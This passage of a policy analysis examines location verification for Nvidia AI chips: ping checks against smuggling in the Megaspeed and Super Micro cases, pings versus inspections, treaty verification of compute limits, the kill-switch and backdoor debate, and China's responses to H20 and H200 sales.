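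Nvidia later visited more warehouses and said it had identified "substantially" all of the chips, but it has not said how many it found there. Jensen Huang says that Nvidia "counted every one". Megaspeed denies smuggling any chips, though American officials still suspect that some went to China.

Suppose every chip had been able to answer pings from a landmark in Singapore. The 86,000 chips that Nvidia found would have passed if they were running. The result for each of the other 50,000 would have depended on where it was:

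| Where the chip was | What a ping would have shown |
|---|---|
| Running elsewhere in Malaysia or Singapore | A fast reply, proving that it was outside China |
| Switched off in a warehouse | No reply |
| Running in China and answering pings | A reply too slow to pass |
| Running in China behind a firewall | No reply |

A smuggler would block the pings, so BIS could not have told whether a chip that didn't reply was in a warehouse in Malaysia or a data centre in Shenzhen. But if each chip had to reply within six months of import, missing replies would have first alerted BIS in late 2023 or 2024, at least a year before the audit.

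The warnings would have been most useful if Nvidia had to stop supplying a customer whose chips did not report their location. Megaspeed imported an average of about 3,900 chips a month. At that rate, a company that sent every chip to China from the start could have obtained about 23,000 before Nvidia cut it off at six months, less than half the number that Nvidia could not find. A shorter deadline would reduce the loss further, but would also cut off honest companies that were still waiting for a building or a power connection.

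If the chips really were in warehouses, their failure to answer pings would have raised a false alarm about smuggling. The alarm would still have been reasonable, since few companies leave $1.7 billion of quickly ageing hardware switched off. Nvidia could also have powered on a few hundred of the stored chips, chosen at random, and had each sign a challenge with its key, which would have been more convincing than counting boxes.

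If the missing chips never left South-East Asia, Epoch AI's estimate is too high. Leaving out Megaspeed, a single disputed case, lowers the rough sum above by more than a quarter, from 610,000 to about 435,000, though the total is still large.

### What pings would have shown at Super Micro

Prosecutors allege that employees of Super Micro sent servers worth $2.5 billion to a front company that passed most of them on to China. According to the indictment, $510 million worth went to China in April and May 2025. At about $31,000 a chip, the average in Epoch AI's data, that is roughly 16,000 chips. Non-working replicas allegedly replaced the real servers during inspections.

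The replicas would have failed a ping check immediately, because they contained no working chips to sign a reply. The real chips could not have passed the check from China either. Press reports identify the buyer as OBON, a Bangkok company, and a chip in Bangkok could reply to a local landmark in under 5 milliseconds. Shenzhen is about 1,700 km from Bangkok, so a round trip between them takes at least 11 milliseconds, even at the speed of light.

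The timing is less favourable. With a six-month deadline for the first reply, the chips shipped in April and May 2025 would have triggered a warning in October or November. That is several months before prosecutors brought charges in March 2026, but the chips could have been running in China for almost half a year by the time of the warning. BIS had also become suspicious without any pings. Epoch AI notes that the agency had put a hold on shipments to the front company long before the indictment became public. Pings would have made the suspicion harder to dismiss, especially after an inspection that appeared to go well.

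A simpler check, comparing the order with the buyer's power supply, might have raised questions about where the servers were going before they shipped. Grunewald points out that they would have needed over 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, while all of Thailand has only a few hundred. In most of the alleged cases he describes, a little-known company ordered far more chips than it had a clear use for.

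The case also supports CSET's advice to have a certified third party run the servers that check location. The people accused of smuggling include a co-founder of Super Micro, which sold the servers in the case. If Super Micro had kept the register of where its chips should be, the accused might have been able to change it.

### Pings and inspections compared by cost

CSET compared pings with physical inspections in a simulation of more than 10 million scenarios. For each scenario, it modelled what both methods would cost and how many diverted chips each would detect. Inspections did not detect more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any scenario.

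CSET expects the advantage of pings over inspections to grow with the number of chips, and the costs suggest why. A ping network needs about the same number of servers whether it checks a thousand chips or a million, and by the highest estimate it costs $12.5 million a year to run. The cost of inspections rises with every site. At an illustrative $20,000 a visit, $12.5 million would pay for 625 visits a year. That might cover the largest data centres once, while pings could check every connected chip every day.

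The result is weaker evidence of how much smuggling the checks would stop. If the model left out a way of cheating, all ten million scenarios leave it out too. A cheap method can also come out ahead on detections per dollar while missing most smuggling. BIS cannot recover a chip from Shenzhen, so a detection is valuable mainly for the later shipments it prevents, which the measure does not count. CSET itself warns that the shortcomings of location verification "have received insufficient attention to date". Avellar and Grunewald would use pings as the first line of detection and send inspectors where the readings look wrong, which would make the choice between the two methods less important.

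### How smugglers might respond

Feldgoise expects location checks to give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, but he calls the amount of smuggling they would deter "unknowable". Epoch AI reports that smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, so a smuggler could make $15,000 to $31,000 before expenses on a chip that costs $31,000. A check that added $1,000 per chip in trouble and bribes would deter few smugglers, but the threat of losing all future supply would be a stronger deterrent.

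Smugglers might also adapt by installing chips in Malaysia, letting them answer pings for a few months and then moving them. Repeated pings would reveal the move, and the delay would cost the smugglers money because chips lose value quickly. A buyer with a good laboratory might try to extract the keys, but would have to do so for each chip. AI Frontiers argues that even an imperfect check could give BIS an early signal and so raise smugglers' risk of getting caught.

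If location checks had halved smuggling in 2025, China would have received about 240,000 fewer H100 equivalents that year. This is slightly more than the computing power of all the H20 chips Nvidia sold there legally. But it is only about a seventh of the growth analysts expected in China's rented computing power between 2026 and the end of 2027.

### What a location check cannot see

A location check shows where a chip is but not who is using it. Megaspeed's 86,000 installed chips would have passed every check while Alibaba and other Chinese companies used them. Such use was generally legal because the rules applied to the chips' owner. Since November 2023, American law has required a licence to export advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, even for use in another country, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing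 Items*. A Chinese company therefore could not freely buy Nvidia chips for its own data centre in Malaysia, but it could rent them from a Singaporean company. Tang and Tran call this "a path of least resistance" for companies that cannot import the chips.

Tighter location checks would probably push some buyers from smuggling chips to renting them. Washington would still gain, because it permanently loses control of smuggled chips. The operator of a data centre in Malaysia, by contrast, can end a customer's access and may need American approval for its next chip order.

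The Commerce Department's November 2026 regulation is meant to close this route. BIS (2026) said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it, and that it brings the rules on remote access closer to those on physical shipments. It requires a licence for the chips inside a data centre once Chinese customers get access to more than roughly 760 H100s, rather than regulating cloud services directly.

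The regulation is broader than it first appears. Morrison Foerster explains that the threshold applies to the combined capacity of data centres that share work and data as one system. A data centre that takes on Chinese customers after buying its chips may also need a licence. American chips in a foreign-made system are not exempt, however small their share of the system's value.

Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Megaspeed's installed chips would exceed the threshold more than a hundred times over if its sites counted as linked. Commerce may also impose import restrictions or new licence requirements on countries that tolerate evasion, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The public can comment until 19 January, so the details may change.

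The regulation still leaves gaps. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s in each of 20 unconnected data centres and have 14,000 in all. Chips spread out this way would be awkward for training one large model, because they would need to exchange data constantly, but they would work well for running finished models. The regulation also exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies. Pinging chips or having an inspector count them would not show whether a rented chip was recommending videos or training a model.

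The licence requirement also depends on what the exporter knows. Avellar and Grunewald suggest finding hidden customers through background checks on buyers and audits of how much capacity a cloud company supplies to each customer. They rate both as moderately effective, and the audits as fairly intrusive. Location data could support such an audit by showing how many chips the company has. If the company had 10,000 chips running but could name customers for only 6,000, the auditor would know that 4,000 were unexplained. But the location check would be only a small part of the audit.

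### Why an agreement on AI would need to locate chips

Governments may one day agree to limit the training of very powerful AI models. Each would then want evidence that the others were complying. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes how a verifier could check a ban on large training runs:

1. Find the AI chips.
2. Set aside the sites that could not take part in a large run.
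3. Check what the chips at the remaining sites are doing.

A verifier could confirm that a country was obeying an agreement to limit large computing runs only if it knew about nearly all of the country's chips. A data centre could keep a record of its work, and the verifier could repeat parts of that work to check the record, then add up the computing time that remained unexplained. Suppose the agreement banned any run as large as 10,000 chips working for 90 days, or 21.6 million chip-hours. A country with a million chips has 2.16 billion chip-hours in that time, so it would have to account for more than 99 per cent of them. If it also had 10,000 chips that the verifier did not know about, even perfect records for the other million could not rule out a banned run.

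*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* favours tracking chips over searching for secret data centres. Developers are getting better at spreading a training run over many sites, so several ordinary-looking buildings with perhaps 5,000 chips each could together break the agreement. Such buildings are hard to find, while only a few factories make the chips. The verifier would record each chip when it was made, or find it through declarations and inspections, and then keep it under observation.

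### How much of the installed base a verifier must cover

By the end of 2026 the world will have bought at least 43 million H100 equivalents. If a forbidden run needs 100,000 of them, the verifier can miss at most about 0.2 per cent of the total, or about 0.02 per cent if the run needs only 10,000. Location checks would therefore have to cover between 99.8 and 99.98 per cent of the chips if one government could gather all the missing ones. Coverage could be lower if the missing chips were scattered among owners who would not cooperate with one another.

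The Chip Security Act alone would cover a fairly small share of the world's AI chips. Since 2022, about 72 per cent of AI computing power has gone to the United States and 10 per cent to China, and the Act's export requirement would apply mainly to new chips within the remaining 18 per cent. It would still be useful there, because a treaty would otherwise need the consent of dozens of governments to find those chips.

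Some chips sold without the feature could still be verified, because an honest owner could install an update or let inspectors in. The problem is the chips whose owners want to keep them hidden. Epoch AI's central estimate is that 660,000 H100 equivalents have been smuggled, which would be enough for at least six forbidden runs. That number would fall very slowly. If 9 per cent of the chips failed each year, about 410,000 would still work after five years. By then, on the lowest estimate of progress that Barnett cites, a run that needs 100,000 chips today would need only about 400.

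Broken chips would also complicate verification. At the low failure rate of 0.45 per cent a year, more than 190,000 of 43 million chips would break and stop responding each year. That is about twice as many as a verifier could ignore if a forbidden run needed 100,000 chips, and about 19 times as many if it needed 10,000. Export investigators can look for suspicious clusters of silent chips and disregard the rest, but a treaty verifier would need owners to hand over dead chips or prove they had destroyed them.

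A register of chips made at the time of sale would help with both problems, even if some chips never responded to a ping. The verifier could subtract the chips it had found from those on the register to learn how many were missing, then ask each government to explain the difference. CNAS (2025) recommended a related step for export enforcement, asking BIS to require notice whenever a controlled chip is exported, re-exported or transferred to a new owner. Being able to check chips against a register is probably the most durable benefit an early requirement could bring to a later agreement, and it depends more on record-keeping than on pings.

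### From one country's check to a shared one

Location checks on exported chips could not serve as treaty verification, even if they covered every chip. The United States would run them to enforce a ban that China never accepted, and Chinese buyers gain whenever enforcement fails. Under a treaty, each side would have to convince the other with evidence that neither could have faked. Chinese officials would rightly doubt a report from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that all American chips were in their declared places.

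Nuclear treaties offer a comparison. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) lists agreements such as START and New START, in which the United States and Russia both accepted limits, so each had something to gain from showing that it complied. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty would combine remote sensors with on-site inspections of suspicious events, much as export officials might combine pings with visits. But it is not on track to enter into force, so a good technical system evidently does not guarantee that governments will agree to use it.

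A shared system would also have to locate chips more precisely. Export enforcement only requires showing that a chip is outside China, but a treaty would require showing that it was in a particular data centre, and a ping cannot distinguish between buildings 50 km apart. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately, without new technology. Pings would therefore supplement inspections. Because pings reveal only a chip's general location, a government that would refuse inspectors might still accept them.

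The first obstacle to using pings would be getting both sides to trust the keys. If Nvidia kept copies of its chips' keys, the US government could obtain them, move 10,000 chips to a secret site, and leave a small computer behind to answer pings in their place. To prevent this, each chip could have two keys, one certified by each side, and sign its answer to each ping with both. The second key could be in a separate processor beside the chip, with a casing that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that engineers could design and test one version of such a device in less than two years and add it to existing chips. The hardware fingerprints that Tee and Happel propose might remove the need for stored keys, if they work for millions of chips.

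Both sides would also need to inspect the code. Each could read the source, compile it and compare the result with what the chip reports it is running. But a compromised chip could give a false report, so both sides would also have to take apart a random sample of chips in their own laboratories. Nvidia has published the code for the program that Fleet Intelligence runs on customers' servers, but the code inside the chip would matter more.

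The landmark servers would also need joint control, because whoever runs one can falsify its clock or position. Each government could place its own server beside the other's, and a chip would pass only if both recorded a fast enough reply. The checks would have to cover American data centres as well as exports. Chinese inspectors would also want access to production records from the factories in Taiwan, because a chip that was never registered would not show up as missing.

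The Chip Security Act requires none of this. A later agreement could reuse mainly the chips' ability to sign challenges, the register if Commerce creates one, and several years of data on how often chips that are where they should be fail to respond. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* lists jointly trusted computing infrastructure among the projects that must start early because they take years. A government that wants an agreement in the 2030s would have to begin that work separately, whether or not Congress passes the bill.

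## Whether location verification is a backdoor

A location check is not a backdoor if the owner knows about it and it can only show where the chip is. When China's internet regulator accused Nvidia in July 2025 of selling chips with backdoors, its notice gave no evidence of one. But a suspicious buyer can't rule a backdoor out either, because Nvidia writes the code inside its chips and can change it later. The argument's fifth premise is about how many customers a location requirement would drive away, which depends partly on how much buyers can check about what the code does.

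### Location, operating data, shutdown and access

A backdoor is a hidden way for someone other than the owner to get into or control a device. People in this debate use the word for four different functions:

| Function | Who controls it | What a hostile operator could do |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting a chip's location | Whoever runs the landmark servers, though the owner can block the reply | Confirm where chips are and count them |
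| Reporting other operating data, such as power use | Whoever receives the data, though the owner may be able to stop the software | Work out when large training runs happen and which machines have outdated software |
| Disabling a chip remotely | Whoever can send the command or withhold permission to run | Halt a company's or a country's AI services |
| Reading or altering the owner's data | Whoever holds the means of entry | Steal a model, read customers' data or falsify results |

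A supplier could hide any of these functions. Hidden location reporting would be spying, but it would not let anyone into the chip or give them control of it. A kill switch is a backdoor only if it is hidden, but one disclosed in the sales contract could do the owner just as much harm.

A ping check needs only location reporting, and the chip can sign a reply without opening the owner's files. A hostile operator would learn little about the site because pings are imprecise. The number of chips is more sensitive, because each chip identifies itself, so a foreign government could count how many a ministry owned. Tech Policy Press warns of a "global digital footprint" that would expose sensitive sites, which is a good reason to limit who sees the readings and how long the data is kept.

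Fleet Intelligence also reports operating data. Its agent on the customer's servers continuously sends readings to Nvidia's cloud service, which keeps them for 365 days by default, according to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)*. A year of power and activity readings could show when an AI developer began a large training run and how long it lasted. The service also records each machine's operating system and driver versions, which would help an intruder choose a target. None of this is needed to find out which country a chip is in. Nvidia designed the service for maintenance, and customers who want only to prove a chip's location have to share much more.

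Nvidia says the software cannot disable a chip because the agent only reads data. Tom's Hardware concludes that even if Nvidia learned from the service that some of its GPUs were in China, it could not switch them off.

The methods that the Chip Security Act would accept include audits and company declarations, which add no function to the chip, and pings, which add only location reporting. But the bill does not stop the Commerce Department from also requiring a kill switch.

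### The summons of 31 July 2025

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over "backdoor safety risks" in its H20 chip. The Trump administration had lifted its block on H20 sales about two weeks earlier (Tang 2025, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops*).

According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), the CAC said in its notice that serious security problems in Nvidia's chips had recently come to light and that American lawmakers wanted exported chips to have tracking features. It added that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technologies for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely were already mature. The CAC cited China's laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information, and told Nvidia to explain the risks and submit supporting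 documents.

The notice did not name the experts, describe a mechanism or give any test results. *Nvidia summoned by China's cyberspace watchdog over security risks* (2025), a report from the state broadcaster CGTN, was more specific about the Americans. It cited Senator Tom Cotton's bill to require location verification and Representative Foster's remark that much of the technology for tracking chips was already in Nvidia's products. Foster's remark supports the claim about tracking but not the one about remote shutdown. A reader's comment on Schneier's security blog post *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (2025) quotes Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, who said he was "skeptical" of a deliberate backdoor because the announcement had so little detail.

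The American AI Action Plan had come out about a week before the CAC's summons, and Geopolitechs considers the American push for location verification the CAC's key reason for acting. But Chinese officials were already warning against foreign chips in general. On 21 July the Ministry of State Security said that some might contain deliberate backdoors, and suggested that people in sensitive posts use Chinese chips and operating systems. The summons therefore probably reflected both a real security concern and an existing campaign for domestic technology, though it is hard to say how much each contributed.

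Nvidia replied the same day that its chips had no backdoors that would give anyone "a remote way to access or control them", according to Export Compliance Daily's *China Asks Nvidia to Explain Possible 'Security Risks' of Exported H20 Chips* (2025). Nvidia thus denied remote shutdown and access to data, but not that someone could locate the chips. Less than five months later, it announced software that could locate them. The CAC was roughly right that the tracking technology was nearly ready, but Nvidia offered it as a program for customers to install, not as a hidden feature of the H20.

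On 1 August a commentary in China's state-run *People's Daily*, "Nvidia, How Can We Trust You?", called for "convincing security proof", according to The Asia Business Daily's *Chinese State Media Also Pressures Nvidia to Submit Security Evidence*. Wang Peng, a researcher at the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences, noted that Nvidia's denial contained no technical evidence. Chinascope, which summarises Chinese media, mentions technical audits, code reviews and third-party checks as ways to build trust. On 10 August a social media account linked to the state broadcaster said that the H20 was neither advanced nor safe and that consumers could choose not to buy it, according to The Express Tribune's *Nvidia H20 chips ‘unsafe for China’, says Chinese state media* (2025).

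Chinese authorities responded by discouraging use of the H20. By 12 August they had sent notices to a range of companies, advising most strongly against using the chip for government and national security work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025).

The legal consequences were much milder. Geopolitechs explains that Chinese law does not usually treat a summons as a penalty, and that the maximum fine for failing to fix a known security defect is 500,000 yuan, about $70,000. A formal cybersecurity review would have been far more serious. The CAC opened one on the American memory maker Micron on 31 March 2023. Micron failed the review on 21 May, and some critical infrastructure operators then had to remove its products. When Geopolitechs wrote about the summons, Nvidia faced only the threat of such a review.

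China has since let in some H200s, which belong to the same Hopper generation as the H20. Regulators would probably not have allowed this if they had found a working kill switch in the H20, although they may have considered the risk acceptable for a small number of chips outside government.

### Nvidia's argument against kill switches

In August 2025, Nvidia set out its position in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, a blog post by its chief security officer, David Reber Jr. The post answered American proposals as well as Chinese accusations. TweakTown's *NVIDIA on its AI GPUs* links the post to an American lawmaker's plan for location verification and "boot restrictions", which would keep some chips from starting.

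Reber argues that a backdoor is dangerous whoever it is meant for, because hackers and hostile governments may find it too. Good security relies on several layers of protection so that no single fault can bring down a system, but a kill switch creates such a fault. The damage could spread well beyond AI companies, since Nvidia's GPUs are in medical scanners, air-traffic radar and city traffic systems.

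Reber's historical example is the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. It encrypted communications but kept copies of the keys where the government could get them. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and Reber says the government backdoor undermined users' confidence.

The Clipper chip comparison fits a kill switch better than a ping check. The Clipper keys could unlock people's messages, but the key in a ping check only signs replies. A thief who copied it could impersonate the chip but could not use it to read the owner's files. However, some customers use attestation to decide which GPUs may receive their encrypted data, and a thief with a copied key might trick them into sending that data to a fake GPU.

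Reber does not object to location checks in themselves. He contrasts hardware controls with "optional software features, controlled by the user", such as the function that finds a lost phone. Fleet Intelligence matched that description when Nvidia first announced it, but it is no longer optional for the foreign neoclouds that must now use it. They still install and run the agent themselves, but presumably risk their supply of chips if they refuse. Nvidia can still argue that the tool gives it no control over a chip, but it can no longer say that every customer is free to decline.

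### The case for Chinese distrust

Chinese officials would have reason to worry even if today's chips contained no kill switch, because Nvidia could add one later in an update that might look like any other. The company supplies the firmware and drivers its chips need and updates them to fix faults and improve performance. Customers can delay an update, but refusing all of them would leave known security holes open.

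The US government also has power over Nvidia. BIS decides which chips the company may export and on what conditions, and the Chip Security Act would let Commerce order new security mechanisms by regulation. An opinion article in ThePrint, an Indian news site, describes a growing perception in China that American export law may allow hidden controls. The idea of disabling chips has had support in Congress, where Foster's early plan was to stop unlicensed chips from starting. Fleet Intelligence went from an optional service to a condition of business in less than a year, without a new law. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* cites a report that cloud providers in the region must join Nvidia's monitoring programme to become official partners.

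A location check also creates a technical risk. A cautious owner can keep AI chips off the internet so that no outside command can reach them, but to answer pings, the owner has to open a connection to a server that may be under foreign control. An attacker might use that connection to exploit a bug in the code that handles the pings. Although the check is not itself a kill switch, the same connection could also carry a shutdown command to one already hidden in the chip.

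A kill switch that waits for a command would still be unreliable against a hostile government. Another reader of Schneier's blog points out that in a data centre that blocks remote connections, such a system would either do nothing or have to disable the chip by itself. A dependable switch would therefore have to disable the chip whenever it stopped receiving permission to run. The owner could detect such a switch by running a sample of chips offline for several months, but this test would miss a switch with a longer delay or one triggered by a particular pattern in ordinary data.

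The strength of the Chinese case depends on the buyer. China's armed forces would be unwise to rely on American chips even without a location check, since updates and hidden hardware would still be a risk. A neocloud in Malaysia needs an internet connection to serve its customers and probably installs Nvidia's updates already, so a ping check adds only a small technical risk. The greater concern is political, because a government that has required one feature may find it easier to require another.

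### Reports of a remote shut-off function

An unsourced subheading in a Thai news report appeared to confirm such fears the day after Nvidia announced its new rule. The subheading of posttoday's *NVIDIA เตรียมปรับข้อบังคับชิป พร้อมติดตามตำแหน่งจากระยะไกล* (2026) says Nvidia is preparing to develop a system for shutting down GPUs remotely, but the article discusses only tracking, Nvidia's new compliance posts and possible problems for Thai data centres.

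Nvidia's announcement does not support the claim. It describes two measures against smuggling, Fleet Intelligence and site inspections, and neither disables chips. It separately describes new protections against unauthorised remote access to cloud computing. A cloud company can comply with those by refusing a customer, without being able to disable the chips. The Thai writer may have confused cutting off a customer with disabling a GPU, but the article does not explain where the claim came from.

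Other coverage has also used the terms loosely. The page title of *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* (Udinmwen, 2026) refers to "hardware-level location tracking", but Fleet Intelligence is software, and Nvidia has said that its GPUs contain no tracking hardware. The difference matters to buyers because they can remove software from a chip they own but can't remove its circuits.

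### What a distrustful buyer could check

Some safeguards let buyers see for themselves what a location feature does, while others depend on Nvidia or the US government keeping its word.

| Safeguard | What a buyer can check | What a buyer has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Published code for the agent | What the program collects and sends | The chip's firmware and Nvidia's handling of the data |
| Software that the owner runs | Whether it stops on command and what traffic it sends | That Nvidia will not make the next version harder to stop |
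| Attestation | Whether the firmware matches Nvidia's approved version | That the approved version is harmless |
| Signed inventory reports | Whether Nvidia issued the report and whether anyone has altered it | That the report is accurate |
| A legal ban on disabling chips | The wording of the law | That future governments will keep and obey it |

Buyers can check the agent fairly thoroughly. They can read its published code and, as Nvidia explains, save samples of its output to see what it collects. A careful buyer would compile the agent from the published code, in case the ready-made version differs. Nvidia's *Usage*, a guide for operators, gives commands for stopping the agent and for deleting the credentials it uses to send data. The agent can also work offline and save its readings to a file, which the owner could inspect before sharing it.

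A smuggler could use the same controls to stop the agent. A mechanism that the owner could not stop would be harder to evade, but if it also disabled a chip that failed to report, as in Barnett's proposal, it would be the kill switch that buyers fear.

Attestation offers limited assurance to a buyer who distrusts Nvidia. The chip measures its own firmware and signs the result with a key that Nvidia certified, and an Nvidia server compares the result with a reference Nvidia wrote. This can reveal tampering by a thief or a corrupt employee, but if Nvidia added a harmful function to the approved firmware, the chip would still pass. Even an independent laboratory that studied the firmware and took sample chips apart could easily miss a small hidden circuit among tens of billions of transistors.

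Signed reports have a similar weakness. According to Nvidia's *Reports*, anyone with Nvidia's public key can confirm that its service produced an inventory and that nobody has changed it since. The signature does not prove that the inventory is correct. Nvidia also does not record these signatures in a public log. If it gave a regulator and a customer different versions of a report, both would pass this check, and the customer would have no log showing the regulator's version.

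Owners could make pings easier to trust by passing them through their own computer. The firewall would let this computer contact only the approved landmark servers, and it would reject any message that was not a challenge of the expected length. The usual design encrypts the connection between the chip and the landmark, which would keep the owner from reading the messages. But a random challenge and its signature don't need to be secret, so the designers could leave them unencrypted and let the owner record every byte.

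Even readable replies could carry a little hidden data. Some types of signature include a random number, which a dishonest manufacturer could replace with about 32 bytes of stolen information. With 20 signatures per check and one check a day, a chip could leak 640 bytes a day. At that rate, one chip would take about two million years to leak a 500-gigabyte AI model, but an encryption key is only 32 bytes and could leak in a single reply. A type of signature that leaves no room for random numbers would largely close this channel.

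Congress could forbid Commerce to require any mechanism that disables a chip or gives access to its owner's data. This ban would cost little, directly answer part of the Chinese case, and go further than the present bill. Foreign buyers could read it, and American companies could cite it in court if an official demanded a kill switch. It would not reassure a government that expects secret orders, and a later Congress could repeal it. But a neocloud in Malaysia or Brazil might find the ban more useful than published code, which it may have no one on staff to check.

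## Whether tracking pushes buyers towards Chinese chips

Location tracking has probably moved few sales to Chinese chipmakers so far. Beijing cited American tracking proposals when it began to discourage purchases of Nvidia chips in 2025, but most of its later decisions seem aimed more at protecting Chinese chipmakers than at avoiding tracking. Chinese companies have kept trying to buy Nvidia chips. In other countries, buyers who dislike tracking will find few Chinese chips for sale before 2028. The argument's fifth premise is that a location requirement would not shrink the Western share enough to cancel the requirement's gains. That premise looks sound for the next two years and less certain afterwards.

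### The steps in the backfire claim

Tracking would strengthen Chinese chipmakers only if four things happened in turn:

1. Tracking makes buyers trust American chips less.
2. Distrustful buyers, or their governments, choose fewer American chips and more Chinese ones.
3. The extra sales bring Chinese chipmakers more money and more programmers who write software for their chips.
4. The money and software lead to more or better Chinese chips, sooner than China would have had them anyway.

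A buyer may distrust a chip and still order it because nothing else is as good. A chipmaker that has already sold everything it can make gains little from another customer.

There is good evidence that tracking raises distrust in Beijing. China's internet regulator cited American tracking proposals when it summoned Nvidia in July 2025. Tang and Tran also argue that stricter monitoring of customers increases a country's counterintelligence worries and gives it a reason to rely on its own computing power. According to Transformer, Nvidia sees backdoors and tracking as the same commercial problem, because both undermine foreign customers' trust in the company.

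It is less clear that distrust changes what Chinese companies want to buy. Liu's *China Demands Companies to Halt Nvidia Chip Orders Over Security Concerns* reports that in the summer of 2025 the regulator ordered ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to suspend purchases of Nvidia chips because of data security concerns. This is the most direct evidence that security fears affected sales. But in The Standard's *Chinese firms still want Nvidia chips despite government pressure not to buy*, Reuters' sources said officials had questioned companies about their H20 purchases and raised information risks, but had not ordered them to stop buying from Nvidia. Demand for Nvidia's chips remained strong because Huawei and its Chinese rival Cambricon could not supply enough chips, and engineers at Chinese companies said Nvidia's performed better.

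This demand seems to have grown, judging by prices. By the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Servers with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips cost more than 20 million yuan. Nvidia's location software supports Blackwell chips best, so the mere ability to track a chip evidently does not deter buyers. But owners can leave the software off, so we cannot infer from the price that they would accept compulsory tracking.

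### Beijing's decisions since 2025

Chinese support for domestic chips began before any American tracking bill. CSIS notes that Beijing used earlier export controls to justify large investments in the Chinese chip designers Biren and Moore Threads. Chinese companies had also built up their stockpile of foreign memory by the end of 2024, before members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025.

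- In April 2025 Washington barred exports of the H20 to China. Tencent and Alibaba responded by buying Nvidia chips from ByteDance, which had stockpiled about $13.7 billion worth, as Chen reports in *Tencent, Alibaba buy Nvidia GPUs from ByteDance stockpile, report says*.
- In mid-July 2025 Washington allowed the H20 again. Chinese officials summoned Nvidia on 31 July and spent August discouraging companies from buying the chip.
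- In September 2025 the internet regulator told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to end their tests and orders of the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip for the Chinese market. Bloomberg Government's *China Tells Tech Cos to Stop Buying Nvidia AI Chips* (2025) first said that the order covered all Nvidia AI chips, then corrected this.
- In December 2025 President Trump allowed sales of the much stronger H200. Chinese companies ordered more than two million.
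- In January 2026 Chinese customs officials told shipping agents that the H200 could not enter the country. Later that month Beijing approved purchases of more than 400,000 by ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, according to The Standard's *China gives nod to ByteDance Alibaba and Tencent to buy Nvidia's H200*. It had not settled the conditions, and one source said the licences were too restrictive for companies to place firm orders.
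- By May 2026 Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers, but Nvidia had still earned nothing from the H200 in China.
- In July 2026 Chinese officials told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could buy limited numbers if they explained how many they needed and why. The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026) put the likely total below 200,000.
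- In August 2026 ByteDance and Tencent received about 10,000 each. China's planning agency was approving purchases case by case and steering most of the chips to Hong Kong, which did not have the electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.
- In October 2026 ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered over three million RTX PRO 5500 cards, a weaker Nvidia product that export rules allow. BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026) gives the combined list price in its title.
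- In early November 2026 about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. On 17 November Nvidia said that it had stopped shipping H200s and related chips to China and had no current plans to resume.

Nvidia gave no reason for the halt, so the halt is not evidence that distrust ended the sales. The company had sold $2.4 billion of these chips to China in the quarter to 25 October, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At about $31,000 each, the average price in Epoch AI's smuggling data, that is roughly 77,000 chips. Grunewald thinks 40,000 have reached the mainland. Many of the others may be in Hong Kong.

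### Four explanations for Beijing's caution

Several motives could explain these decisions, and each predicts a different pattern.

| Explanation | What it predicts | How well the prediction held |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of tracking and backdoors | Stricter limits as tracking advances, with the strictest for sensitive users | Fairly well in 2025, poorly in 2026 |
| Protection of Chinese chipmakers | Limits whenever American chips become available, with exceptions where Chinese chips are weak or scarce | Well, with one doubtful case |
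| Bargaining with Washington | Refusals that win concessions, and approvals in return for them | Once, but not since |
| Reaction to American bans and remarks | Limits after hostile acts, and relaxation after friendly ones | Poorly over months, better over years |

Security was a serious consideration for Beijing in the summer of 2025. Chinese officials' strongest warnings were against using the H20 for government work, which fits a fear of backdoors. But several later steps towards tracking did not make Beijing stricter. Nvidia announced its location software in December 2025, and Beijing approved the H200 for three companies the next month. Beijing offered more companies limited purchases in July 2026, shortly after the newest version of the Chip Security Act appeared.

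The H200 is an imperfect test of this explanation, because Nvidia first offered location checks for Blackwell chips. Chinese officials may have thought the older H200 safer, though it belongs to the same generation as the H20 they had warned about. *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite U.S. blacklist, records show* (2026) describes procurement records of an October 2026 purchase by a blacklisted university with close ties to the Chinese armed forces. This purchase is harder to explain. The records do not establish that Beijing approved it, but if security fears alone determined Chinese policy, officials should have stopped a buyer like this one first.

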